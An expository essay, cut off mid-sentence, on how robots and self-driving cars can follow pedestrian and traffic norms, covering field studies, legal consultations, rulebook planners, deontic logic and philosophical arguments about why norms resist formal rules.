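The Scottish Law Commission's summary of a joint consultation with the Law Commission of England and Wales mentions many cases of pedestrians stepping in front of automated vehicles during trials. Some vehicles had trouble leaving a car park because people would not give way. These reports support Millard-Ball, but they don't include how many other people let the vehicles pass.

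One could reply to him that people also yield from courtesy and habit, which the table of costs leaves out. Zhou provides some evidence for this in a field study at the Marineterrein, a former navy base in Amsterdam that is open to the public. An operator drove a knee-high robot at about 1 m/s while walking nearby and trying not to look connected with it. The operator ignored everyone in the robot's way, stopping only if someone was within half a metre in front of it. In more than 30 hours, observers recorded 427 conflicts, or potential collisions. The robot had to make an emergency stop in only 13. In the rest, people yielded, most of them well in advance.

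The observers noted who yielded late or not at all:

- People standing still were the least willing to move. Five of 14 such encounters ended in an emergency stop, compared with eight of the other 413.
- Groups of three or more yielded later than pairs, and pairs later than people on their own.
- People who looked older yielded later than younger people on narrow pavements, but earlier on wide ones.
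- People with pushchairs left the robot less room and looked at it for longer. The observers thought they expected it to give way, but there were only seven of them.

Zhou explains these patterns by awareness and effort. People facing each other in a group may not notice a robot, and moving aside takes more effort for someone with a pushchair or poor mobility. In the game, then, not everyone loses exactly 1 point by waiting, so a considerate robot would have to estimate how much the particular person it meets would lose.

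On all three occasions when the robot met someone carrying big boxes, the operator made it give way, against instructions, and noticed only afterwards. This is evidence that people yield out of habit. Fear of being hit can't explain it, because the operator was not in the robot's path.

Some people tested the robot. Nine deliberately blocked it, and others jumped over it or pretended to kick it. Three of the nine made it stop, but five moved away at the last moment, and the observers had the impression that these five gave up because the robot didn't react. We would expect this from the game when a machine seems unlikely to yield.

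The study still doesn't refute Millard-Ball. Passers-by couldn't have known that the robot would always stop half a metre short, so many may have yielded from caution, whereas his prediction is about what people do once they have learned that a machine will stop. A proper test would run a machine that always yields on the same streets for months and record whether people become bolder. People who yielded also didn't always approve of how the robot behaved. After 12 encounters, people felt strongly that the robot should have adapted, and in nine of those they had moved out of its way early.

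### The halting problem

Courtesy towards a machine achieves nothing if the machine doesn't respond to it. Barry Brown, who also worked on the airport study, analysed such failures with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen in *The Halting Problem* (2023), using 18 hours of film from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. One episode, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), went like this:

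1. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, where there is no marked crossing.
2. A self-driving car approaches and slows down.
3. The two adults wave it on.
4. The car stops right beside them and stays there for 11 seconds.
5. The family starts to cross.
6. The car starts moving, and they jump back onto the pavement.
7. The person in the back seat lowers the window and shouts an apology, explaining that the car drives itself.

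The family offered the car priority, and a human driver would probably have nodded and driven on. When the car stopped instead, the family had to guess whether it was yielding or had stopped for some other reason. Using the values in the table, someone who thinks there is even a 5% chance that the car will pull away expects to lose 5 points by going and 1.95 by waiting. A car can therefore be programmed to let people cross and still leave both sides waiting, because the people aren't sure enough that it will stay stopped. Millard-Ball's pedestrians present an engineer with the opposite problem, because they are sure that the car will wait.

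Brown's *Driverless cars*, in The Conversation, reports that the cars most often halted in unusual situations. Brown disputes that stopping is neutral, since a car that stops in front of a fire engine creates its own hazard. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how road users combine elements of movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. A driver who brakes early and gently has made an offer before stopping, while one who brakes late at the kerb may only have failed to find a gap.

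The videos come from enthusiasts, date from 2023 or earlier, and don't show how often such episodes occur. Driving software has changed since then, but Brown described the problem as current in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026). He said computers struggle with the fundamental skill of driving slowly or quickly to show one's intentions.

### Signalling a side in a hallway

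A robot can also show its intentions by where it moves. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested this in a hallway 2 m wide. They calculated the legibility of a movement from the probability that a watching pedestrian would assign to the robot's intention. For a choice between passing on the left and on the right, this is

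P(left) = exp(−C_left / λ) / [exp(−C_left / λ) + exp(−C_right / λ)],

where C_left is low if the robot's movement so far looks like an efficient way of going left, and λ measures how inattentive the pedestrian is. If C_left is lower than C_right by 0.2, an attentive person with λ = 0.1 would be 88% sure of left, and a distracted one with λ = 0.4 only 62% sure. The planner rewards movements that raise this probability early.

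In the first study, 45 people walked back and forth putting stickers on easels while a robot drove towards them at up to 0.33 m/s. Each person met five versions of the robot. To measure coordination, the researchers found the moment from which the two were on courses that would keep their centres at least 0.8 m apart, and counted the seconds from then until they were closest:

| What the robot signalled | Seconds before closest point | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (1–9) |
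|---|---|---|---|
| The side already emerging from both parties' movements | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| A side chosen at random | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

Both ends of the hallway lay straight ahead, so the robot signalled its destination by driving down the middle. This was useless to people, who already knew where it was going and needed to know how it would get past them.

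Across all versions, the person and the robot passed on the same side in 69% of encounters, so there was a convention. When the robot signalled nothing or only its destination, people chose the side themselves and followed the convention 76% and 81% of the time, respectively, but the conflict was resolved latest in these versions. The robot with a random side followed the convention only about half the time, but it gave people roughly a second more to adjust, and they made fewer abrupt changes of speed.

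An engineer who encodes "keep right" only as a rule about sides leaves out timing. People can work with either side if they find out early which one the robot will take. A better rule would have the robot start with the usual side, move there visibly while the person is still some way off, and switch if the person is already heading for that side. In a planner, this means a small penalty for using the unusual side instead of a hard constraint.

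The ratings support letting the robot switch. People preferred the two versions that responded to them. They found the random-side robot no more competent than the silent one, and one person complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". In a second study, another 45 people did a listening exercise on a phone while walking, and their ratings of the robots no longer differed. But they still resolved conflicts earlier with the robots that signalled, at 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.81 seconds for the silent one.

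These were slow, one-on-one meetings with participants from a university, whose average age was about 23. On a crowded pavement, a robot that signals left to one person may be moving into the path of another. A shared convention about which side to pass on probably matters more there, because it coordinates people who haven't yet seen each other.

### May a car edge forward through pedestrians?

Signals of this kind help when both sides want to get past, but they help less when a crowd has no intention of letting the car through. A human driver with right-of-way sometimes creeps forward until people make room. In the consultation mentioned earlier, the two UK law commissions asked whether anyone should ever program a self-driving car to do this if a person who didn't move could be injured.

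According to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis, 125 respondents answered this question. About 60 were strongly against, and about 30 argued in favour, most of them with conditions. Many opponents found the idea shocking. Disability groups pointed out that a deaf or blind person may not notice the car, and that a wheelchair user may be unable to move away quickly. Others objected to giving a vehicle the same claim to the street as a person. The commissions themselves had already warned that people blocking the road may be standing round a casualty, which a human driver would see at once but a car's software might not.

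Fox argued that other road users will take priority over a completely safe vehicle in every interaction, so the software must include some small probability of hitting people or penalising them in some other way. The developer Wayve expected that vehicles would need to edge forward in most city centres. The company FiveAI and the law firm Mills & Reeve observed that people who step in front of vehicles already accept some risk.

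A car could impose "some other cost" by crowding people without ever touching them. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, distinguished edging forward to encourage people to move from deliberately allowing contact. By the formula above, a milder threat has to be carried out more often. If a pedestrian can lose at most 3 points, the car must be ready to go half the time. The Amsterdam robot is some evidence that a machine can make progress this way, since it rarely had to stop, even though it always did so before reaching anyone. But it didn't face a crowd, and people might have learned its limits within a few weeks. Crowding also doesn't work on someone who can't see or hear the vehicle, so the disability groups' objection applies here too.

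Respondents suggested other solutions, including audible warnings, routes that avoid crowds, and spraying water. Many wanted the car to hand control to a human, which would not work if nobody aboard could drive. Some proposed making it an offence to obstruct an automated vehicle, while the walking and cycling charity Sustrans opposed any law that would stop people from crossing where they wish. In *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), the road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart said makers must first prove their cars can detect people "with 100% safety", a standard no sensor is likely to meet.

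The consultation produced no agreement. The commissions suggested that a working group of developers and regulators under an independent chair, similar to one in Singapore, consider how road rules apply to automated vehicles. They left the group's legal status for their final report. According to TransportXtra's *Law Commission recommends Automated Vehicles Act with new regulatory powers*, that report recommended moving liability from the human driver to the company behind the self-driving system. Under such a law, a company that wrote Fox's small probability into its software would be liable for the injury when it occurred.

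## What should a machine do when norms conflict or cannot all be met?

A car facing a crowd that won't part must either press people to move or hold up everyone behind it, so it will break a norm either way. Smaller conflicts like this come up constantly. Suppose a robot in a corridor has two routes. Option A takes it 0.2 m into someone's personal space and delays it by 2 seconds. Option B avoids the intrusion but delays it by 40 seconds.

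### Weights and strict priorities

A planner that adds up weighted penalties needs a weight for each norm. At 1 point per second and 10 points per 0.1 m of intrusion, A scores 22 and B scores 40, so the robot takes A. At 20 points per 0.1 m, A scores 42 and B still scores 40, so the robot takes B. The choice flips at 19 points, but as at the bus shelter, the arithmetic doesn't determine the right weight.

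Setting larger penalties for serious harms doesn't fully solve this, because enough small penalties can always add up to more than a large one. If a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and each second of delay carries one point, the planner will accept a collision to avoid a delay of 17 minutes. An engineer can rule out collisions with a hard constraint, but the planner will still trade the remaining norms against each other.

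Weighted sums can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose option A intrudes 0.2 m and causes a 2-second delay, B causes a 40-second delay without intruding, and C intrudes 0.1 m and causes a 25-second delay. If each second adds one point and each 0.1 m adds k points, A scores 2 + 2k, B scores 40 and C scores 25 + k. The lowest score wins, so C beats A only if k is above 23, and beats B only if k is below 15. No value of k selects C, although plenty of people might choose it.

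The same method works for norms written as logic. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) defines a norm as a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is a formula in linear temporal logic and w is a positive weight that represents the norm's importance. Its example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with a duty, a safety norm, a moral norm and a social norm. When the robot can't satisfy them all, the weights determine which norms it violates.

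A strict priority order doesn't need weights for trading one norm against another. The planner compares the options on the most important norm and looks at the next one only to break a tie. If personal space comes first, the robot always picks B, even if B takes 40 minutes and A intrudes by only a millimetre. Two routes hardly ever intrude by exactly the same amount, so the lower norms almost never affect the choice, and noise in the laser scanner may determine it.

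One remedy is to ignore small differences in intrusion, say those under 5 cm, but this can leave the planner without a best option. For example, three routes might intrude by 0, 4 and 8 cm and cause delays of 40, 20 and 2 seconds. The second route beats the first, and the third beats the second, because each is faster and the 4 cm difference is ignored. But the first beats the third, because the 8 cm difference between them is too large to ignore.

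### Rulebooks

Some of these problems are easier to handle if the engineer doesn't have to rank everything. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rule is a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0 for how badly it breaks the rule. No outcome counts as infeasible, since a car has to do something even when every option is bad. A speed-limit rule can count the seconds spent above 45 km/h, and a rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to them, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes.

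A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths, from the shortest (a) to the longest (d):

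| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes |
| b | no | no | yes |
| c | no | yes | no |
| d | no | yes | no |

Suppose the rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between, unranked against each other. Then b, c and d all beat a, and c beats d because it is shorter. But b and c are incomparable, since each does worse on one of the middle rules and no higher rule separates them, so the car may take either. If the engineer later ranks clearance above lane keeping, c becomes the best path, and with the opposite order b does. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority in this way never overturns a strict preference the rulebook already contained.

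Rulebooks include both earlier methods. If the engineer ranks every rule above or below every other, the result is a strict order. If two rules have equal rank, the engineer may merge them into a weighted sum. For the robot in the corridor, if delay and personal space have equal rank, A and B cannot be compared until someone supplies weights. The choice then depends, as before, on whether the relative weight is above 19. A rulebook improves on a single weighted sum because higher-ranked rules stay out of the sum, so no amount of delay can justify a collision.

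The ranking can still have harsh results. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues presented a planner with two simulated vehicles that appeared 12 m ahead, one in each lane, approaching at 1 m/s. The planner's car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop and could not avoid a collision. With one rule for all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault ranked above avoiding those that others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. The second ranking avoided fault but led to a harder crash, and a strict ranking puts no limit on how much harder the crash may be.

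According to Censi and colleagues, nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They would sort these into about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and regard the order of the other groups as open to discussion.

### Relaxing constraints level by level

Another approach keeps the constraints strict but drops some of them when the robot can't meet them all. Wang, Ike and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model*, built a system called NaviWM, in which a large language model chooses the robot's movements. It works with four constraints. Here d is the distance between the centres of the robot and a person, and ρ is the sum of their radii:

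- S (activity): d ≥ ρ + the distance that suits what the person is doing, for every person;
- D (general distance): d ≥ ρ + a fixed minimum, for every person;
- N (no collision): d ≥ ρ, for every person;
- T (time): the robot finishes within a time limit.

The robot must find an action that satisfies

(S ∧ D ∧ N ∧ T) ∨ (S ∧ N ∧ T) ∨ (D ∧ N ∧ T) ∨ (N ∧ T).

The four brackets are levels 1 to 4. The language model first looks for an action that meets level 1. If that action fails a check for collision risk, the model tries level 2, and so on.

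The order of the attempts matters more than the formula. Anything that satisfies one of the first three brackets also satisfies the fourth, so the formula is equivalent to N ∧ T, and a robot that went straight to level 4 would satisfy it. The formula also never relaxes the time limit. With a limit of 30 seconds, the robot in the corridor would have to take A, however much the person minded. And because S and D cover every person, both are false if the robot can't avoid crowding even one person, and at level 4 it is then free to crowd everyone else too. A rulebook handles this better, since its rules can measure how many people the robot crowds and by how much.

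If even level 4 fails the check, NaviWM uses the resulting action anyway. The lowest level therefore doesn't guarantee collision-free movement, although Wang and colleagues say it does.

They tested NaviWM in a simulator with five or ten people. The table compares language models prompted directly with the same models inside NaviWM:

| Model and scene | Success rate | Uncomfortable interactions | Breaches of activity preferences |
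|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 5 people | 60% → 100% | 62 → 51 | 89 → 71 |
| GPT-5, 10 people | 40% → 80% | 87 → 72 | 170 → 185 |
| GPT-4o, 5 people | 30% → 60% | 41 → 81 | 45 → 65 |
| GPT-4o, 10 people | 30% → 60% | 70 → 87 | 115 → 173 |

The robots reached their goals more often but didn't always disturb people less. Wang and colleagues explain the rise from 170 to 185 by exposure, since a robot that crashes early has less time to disturb anyone. That is plausible for GPT-5, whose breaches per unit of path length fell by about 17%. For GPT-4o among ten people, breaches rose by about a third per unit of path length, though they fell per unit of time.

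These results provide little evidence about the relaxation. The researchers tested versions of NaviWM with some parts removed, but never removed only the four levels. All the success rates are multiples of 10%, so each setting may have had as few as ten runs. On real robots, they used only the level 1 reasoning to save time, so the physical trials didn't test what happens when the robot has to compromise.

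### Duties that arise from breaking a duty

A person who has to squeeze past someone usually says "excuse me". NaviWM's levels tell the robot which constraints to drop, but not what it owes the people it then crowds. Philosophers call a duty that applies only because another has been broken a contrary-to-duty obligation. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are surprisingly hard to write in logic. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, but not if he doesn't. An equivalent set for a robot is:

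1. The robot ought not to enter the person's space.
2. It ought to be that, if the robot does not enter, it gives no warning.
3. If the robot enters, it ought to give a warning.
4. The robot enters.

All four can plainly be true together. Standard deontic logic writes "it ought to be that p" as Op. With e for "the robot enters" and w for "it gives a warning", the sentences become:

1. O¬e
2. O(¬e → ¬w)
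3. e → Ow
4. e

In this logic, if a conditional ought to hold and its "if" part ought to hold, then its "then" part ought to hold too. So sentences 1 and 2 imply that the robot ought not to warn (O¬w), but 3 and 4 imply that it ought to (Ow). The logic has an axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), so the four sentences contradict each other.

Deleting the axiom doesn't help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that the rest of the logic still implies that if one thing is both obligatory and forbidden, everything is both. Rewriting sentence 3 as O(e → w), to match sentence 2, removes the contradiction, but the sentence then adds nothing because it already follows from O¬e, as does O(e → the robot speeds up).

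In temporal logic, once a robot breaks the constraint □¬e ("it never enters"), the formula is false whatever the robot does next. A planner with only this constraint then ranks warning the person no higher than saying nothing.

A popular repair makes the condition part of the obligation. O(q | p) means that q ought to hold given p, and one way to define it is by ranking the possible outcomes. It is true if q holds in all the best outcomes among those where p holds. For the robot, the ranking might be, from best to worst:

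1. it stays out and gives no warning;
2. it stays out but gives a needless warning;
3. it enters and gives a warning;
4. it enters without a warning.

In the best outcome the robot stays out, so O¬e holds. If it stays out, silence is better, so O(¬w | ¬e) holds. If it enters, a warning is better, so O(w | e) holds. None of these obligations conflicts any longer with the fact that the robot enters. A planner can use the same ranking as a set of penalties, such as 0, 1, 10 and 15, and a robot that can no longer avoid entering will then warn.

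It is less clear when the duty to warn begins. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Judith Decew's argument that a condition must be settled before the duty attached to it takes effect, since anyone who can still keep a promise ought to keep it. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop, so it can still avoid entering until half a second before it would reach the boundary. A warning given then would be too late to be useful. An engineer could start the duty when the planner commits to a route that crosses the boundary, but the robot shouldn't then treat its duty to stay out as finished. The encyclopedia objects to another solution, by Carmo and Jones, because it lets people escape an obligation just by deciding to break it. The robot should probably warn early and keep looking for a way around, at the risk of an occasional needless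 warning.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) suggests a practical way to test such duties. In its example, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to order more. To check a follow-up duty, the researchers force the agent to break the first duty and verify what it ought to do next. A tester could likewise start a robot inside someone's personal space and see whether it warns that person.

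Entering should count as a breach of the rule, even though it might seem simpler to treat it as an exception, as defeasible logic does with exceptions in traffic law. An exception would cancel the duty that a breach leaves in force. If the robot entered only because it planned badly, it did something wrong even if it gave a perfect warning, and its log should record that.

### Emergencies

Some departures from a norm really are exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch but has to rush a choking child to hospital. The two duties conflict, but everyone agrees that the child comes first, so this isn't a dilemma. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a parent speeds to hospital with a dying child, and says there is no reason to punish the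 parent for speeding. A planner that adds a penalty for every breach would still penalize the speeding unless the engineer switches the penalty off.

An emergency can raise or lower the priority of the robot's own task. For the hospital robot discussed earlier, which carries an urgently needed drug, arriving becomes more important than politeness. In a fire, a delivery robot's errand hardly matters compared with staying out of people's way.

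Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, studied the second kind of case. In a computer game, 56 people escaped from a virtual hotel after a fire alarm, through a corridor 2.2 m wide and 30 m long with four robots in it. For half of them, the corridor had niches in the walls large enough for a robot. Everyone made the escape four times, with the robots behaving differently each time, and ranked the four behaviours from 1 (best) to 4:

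| Behaviour | What the robots did | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | pulled over to the side, or into the niches if there were any | 1.29 |
| LineEscape | moved along the walls towards the exit | 2.25 |
| Freeze | stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| ShortestPath | drove down the middle towards the exit | 3.55 |

The researchers describe freezing as the industry's default when a robot meets a crowd. Freezing satisfies a rule against running into people, but four stationary robots in a narrow corridor are obstacles. ShortestPath clears the robots out of the building quickly, but it came last, and participants rated it the most selfish and obstructive. People's smallest distance from the robots averaged 1.66 m when the robots hid in niches and 0.81 m when they pulled over in the plain corridor. People also felt calmer when the robots hid in niches.

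Participants felt more delayed by LineEscape when the corridor had niches that the robots didn't use, although their measured movements were much the same with or without niches. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect a robot to use an obvious refuge and judge it more harshly if it doesn't. This explanation is tentative because they did not measure expectations directly, the effect was small, and whether people had consciously noticed the niches made no significant difference.

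The study supports putting clear passage above the robot's own progress in a fire. It doesn't show that the alarm changed anyone's priorities, because every trial was an emergency, with no ordinary walk for comparison. People might prefer robots that hide even when there is no emergency, though a delivery robot that hid from every passer-by would complete few deliveries. The participants were also all aged 18 to 34 and met the robots alone. In a dense crowd, a robot parked against the wall narrows the corridor, and the researchers acknowledge that LineEscape may work better there.

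An engineer could implement the change of order with two rulebooks and a switch between them. A fire alarm is a convenient trigger because the building can send it directly to the robots, and a false alarm only delays a delivery. But a robot beside the bus shelter receives no such signal when the child in the pushchair starts choking. A switch that gives the robot more priority, as in the hospital, also needs more protection against false alarms, because other people bear the consequences of a mistake.

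The engineer must also decide what happens to the robot's original task. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) compared agents that may depart from an assigned task when a moral obligation comes up. Some maximised good outcomes, some enforced norms as constraints, and others did both. The designs differed in how they traded off rescues, completed tasks and compliance with norms. Among the agents that did both, those that also preserved their commitment to the task behaved substantially differently from those that didn't. A delivery robot in a niche therefore needs a rule for when to come out and finish its round.

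## Is there a principled reason why norms escape the rules written for them?

A delivery robot is approaching a woman who is standing still on a pavement, a metre and a half from the kerb and facing the road. She may be queueing at a food van, waiting to cross, posing for a friend with a camera on the far side of the street, or lost. The robot can pass in front of her or behind her. Its engineer has given it the rule "Do not pass in front of anyone who is waiting". If she is queueing or about to cross, the rule seems right. If she is lost, the robot can pass on either side. If she is posing, it should go behind her, though it is debatable whether she counts as waiting.

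Every formalisation so far has gone wrong somewhere. Four arguments from philosophy, sociology and early artificial intelligence research suggest that any formula would, so the particular formulas may not be to blame. The arguments vary a good deal in strength, and not all of them are specifically about norms.

### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, a mathematician and philosopher of the Vienna Circle, introduced open texture in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. According to Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann's German term for it translates as "porosity of concepts". Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size, a friend who vanishes and reappears, and a metal that passes every test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. English speakers know how to use "cat" and "gold", but their past use of these words doesn't settle what to call such things.

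Margalit, in *Open Texture*, gives a compact version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To settle how a word applies in every possible situation, people would have to envisage all those situations.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. So no set of rules settles the word's application in every possible situation.

The first premise isn't true of every word. "Even number" either applies or doesn't apply to any given number, including numbers nobody has thought of. Waismann restricted his claim to empirical terms, where it is more plausible because features that normally occur together can occur separately. Open texture also differs from ordinary vagueness. Ogleznev interprets open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and adds that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. For example, an engineer can replace "near the kerb" with "within 1 m of the kerb", but in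 a street design that nobody had in mind, it may still be unclear what counts as the kerb.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took the idea into law with the rule "No vehicles in the park". Bix (1991) describes Hart's view that legal rules typically have a core of plain meaning. A family car is clearly a vehicle, while roller skates and toy cars fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where the rule is uncertain. Lon Fuller challenged the core as well as the penumbra with the case of a working military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller wanted to show that the words of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by themselves.

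Both kinds of trouble can arise in cases like that of the woman on the pavement. Suppose the food van takes orders by phone, and customers stand wherever they like until their phones buzz. People have used the word "queue" for standing in line, so its past use doesn't settle whether she is in one. Fuller's kind of trouble arises with a man leaning on a wall who has been waiting half an hour for a lift home. He is certainly waiting, but nobody would mind a robot passing in front of him.

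Most of the robot's difficulty with the woman comes from missing information about what she is doing, which she could supply in a few words. Open texture is a harder problem, and it arises only when everyone knows the facts and still can't say whether the word applies. Ben-Yami (2025) criticises Waismann himself for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge.

One objection is that if past use settles nothing, the robot may have no right verdict to miss. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) supports the view that some possible cases have no right answer about whether a term applies. Shapiro and Roberts, in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, discuss the word "mother" when one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth. Once someone knows every fact about both women, no question remains about which is the real mother. By the same reasoning, an engineer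 may decide whether phone customers count as queueing, and the robot makes no mistake either way.

This objection succeeds against the claim that every rule gets some verdict wrong, at least where open texture is the only reason given. But the engineer's decision can become wrong later. If the van's customers start treating a phone order as a place in line and resent anyone who ignores it, a new norm exists, and the robot's old setting breaks it. Open texture therefore gives engineers a reason to keep revising their definitions, but it doesn't show that the definitions were bad when they wrote them.

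### The rule-following regress

In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to add 2 and writes the series correctly up to 1,000. The pupil then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists he is going on in the same way. His teacher can't refute him by pointing at the earlier numbers, because they also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". If she explains what "the same way" means, he may interpret her explanation just as oddly.

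From this one can build an argument about rules in general:

1. Any finite set of examples and instructions fits more than one way of going on.
2. If a person needed a further rule to pick the right way, that rule would also fit more than one way of going on, and so they would need another, without end.
3. People do apply rules successfully.
4. So at some point they apply a rule without consulting another one.

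Wittgenstein thought that people know how to apply a rule through training and shared practice. They walk the way a signpost's finger points without a second signpost to explain the first. *Using Legal Rules in an Indeterminate World* (Gregg, 1999) quotes Hart's similar remark about law, that a rule cannot "step forward to claim its own instances". Gregg adds that applying a rule often takes competence that the rule doesn't contain.

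One of Gregg's examples is David Sudnow's 1965 study of public defenders, who bargain over guilty pleas. The penal code defined burglary, but it didn't describe how lawyers reduced a burglary to a lesser charge. They compared each case with the burglaries they usually saw, considering any damage to the premises, the part of town, and the defendant's race and social class. The statute mentioned none of these factors. So designers shouldn't always want a machine to copy what competent people do outside the rules.

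The robot has to work out what "in front of" means for the woman on the pavement. Her feet point at the road, but she has turned her head towards the van. The engineer can add a rule that a person's front is where their chest faces, but then someone has to decide how this applies to a woman twisting round for a photograph.

A programmer will object that a computer doesn't interpret anything. Suppose a detector gives a woman a score of 0.83 for "waiting", and the program sends the robot behind anyone who scores above 0.8. The robot goes behind her, and no regress starts, because the hardware can carry out the instruction without understanding it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the regress would leave a machine unable to act.

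A machine can execute a rule without acting correctly. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke pointed out that a calculating machine can break down, and that nobody can tell a breakdown from normal working without some idea of what the machine was supposed to calculate. A machine that added 4 after 1,000 would follow its mechanism as faithfully as any other. Likewise, if the woman is lost and the robot makes a long detour behind her, every instruction may have run perfectly. The detour is a mistake only by the standard of people who know how to use "waiting". The misplaced bracket in the formula for rule 170 was the same kind of mistake. Having a machine execute the rule therefore moves the judgement to the people who define the terms, set the threshold and check the results.

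But the regress is a weak explanation of why norms escape rules. It applies just as much to adding 2, and calculators add very reliably. They are reliable in practice because people agree almost completely about sums, so the designers know what to aim at. If norms are harder to program than arithmetic, there must be another reason, such as how much the people who follow them disagree.

### Exceptions nobody listed

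Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology, thought that Wittgenstein had left out the most interesting part. *Sacks and Garfinkel, Early On* (Burns, 2025) reports a taped conversation, probably from 1963 or 1964, between Garfinkel and the sociologist Harvey Sacks. Garfinkel said that he could see what Wittgenstein meant by a "language game" but couldn't state once and for all what counts as one. He called this "a strange face of et cetera". The et cetera problem is that any description or instruction leaves out circumstances that may turn out to matter. Sacks had written that a description "could be indefinitely extended". People cope by treating every rule as if it ended with an unspoken "and so on".

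Garfinkel (1967), in *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, had students write down an ordinary conversation and, alongside it, what the speakers took each other to mean. In one, a husband tells his wife that their four-year-old son put a penny in a parking meter without being lifted. She asks, "Did you take him to the record store?" To explain how her question follows from his remark, the student had to add that the penny meant the car had stopped while the boy was there, that the wife already knew about a stop at the record store, and that she was asking whether it came before or after the nursery school. The explanation is much longer than the conversation and still takes a lot for granted.

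Garfinkel had 23 students insist that friends or acquaintances clarify what they said. When a woman mentioned a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant, and she answered with hostility that "a flat tire is a flat tire". Others went red, hid behind a magazine or asked whether the student was ill. Garfinkel selected these examples from 25 anecdotes and presented them as typical, but they suggest that people feel entitled to leave part of what they mean unstated. An engineer who asks pedestrians to list every exception to a norm can expect a short list and some irritation. Written instructions have the same gaps. *Ethnomethodology* (Lehn, 2017) describes how Garfinkel's coders, who classified records according to instructions, had to rely on considerations that the instructions didn't contain.

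The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), described the same difficulty for programs that reason about action, and called it the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, you need oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. However long the list grows, someone can add to it. The argument for norms goes like this:

1. A norm holds only if nothing unusual interferes.
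2. Whatever list of interferences an engineer writes, someone can think of another.
3. So no rule that depends on a complete list of its exceptions can ever be finished.

The robot may pass in front of the woman if she waves it through, if the pavement behind her is wet concrete, or if a child is about to run into it from that side. It may not pass in front of someone who is bending down there to pick up her keys, even if she is lost.

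McCarthy's own answer was that a program doesn't need the complete list. It can assume that nothing interferes except what follows from the facts at hand, and withdraw the assumption when it learns more. Defeasible logic, which the rules for overtaking used, works in a similar spirit. McCarthy's method, circumscription, adds the following to a set of facts A about a predicate P:

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x)).

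Here Φ stands for any condition the program might try. If Φ satisfies everything that A requires of P, and covers only things that P covers, then P covers nothing more than Φ does. This means P is true only of the things that the facts require it to be true of.

For the robot, let P(z) mean "z prevents passing in front". Among the facts are that a photograph prevents it if she is posing, a queue prevents it if she is queueing, and a crossing prevents it if she is about to cross. If the robot can establish, or provisionally assume, that she is doing none of these, it can try the Φ that is false of everything. This Φ satisfies A, so the robot concludes that nothing prevents the pass and goes in front. If a camera then comes into view and the robot infers that she is posing, that Φ no longer satisfies A and the robot must drop the conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion.

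The method removes the need to check an endless list, but the robot still has to get several things from somewhere:

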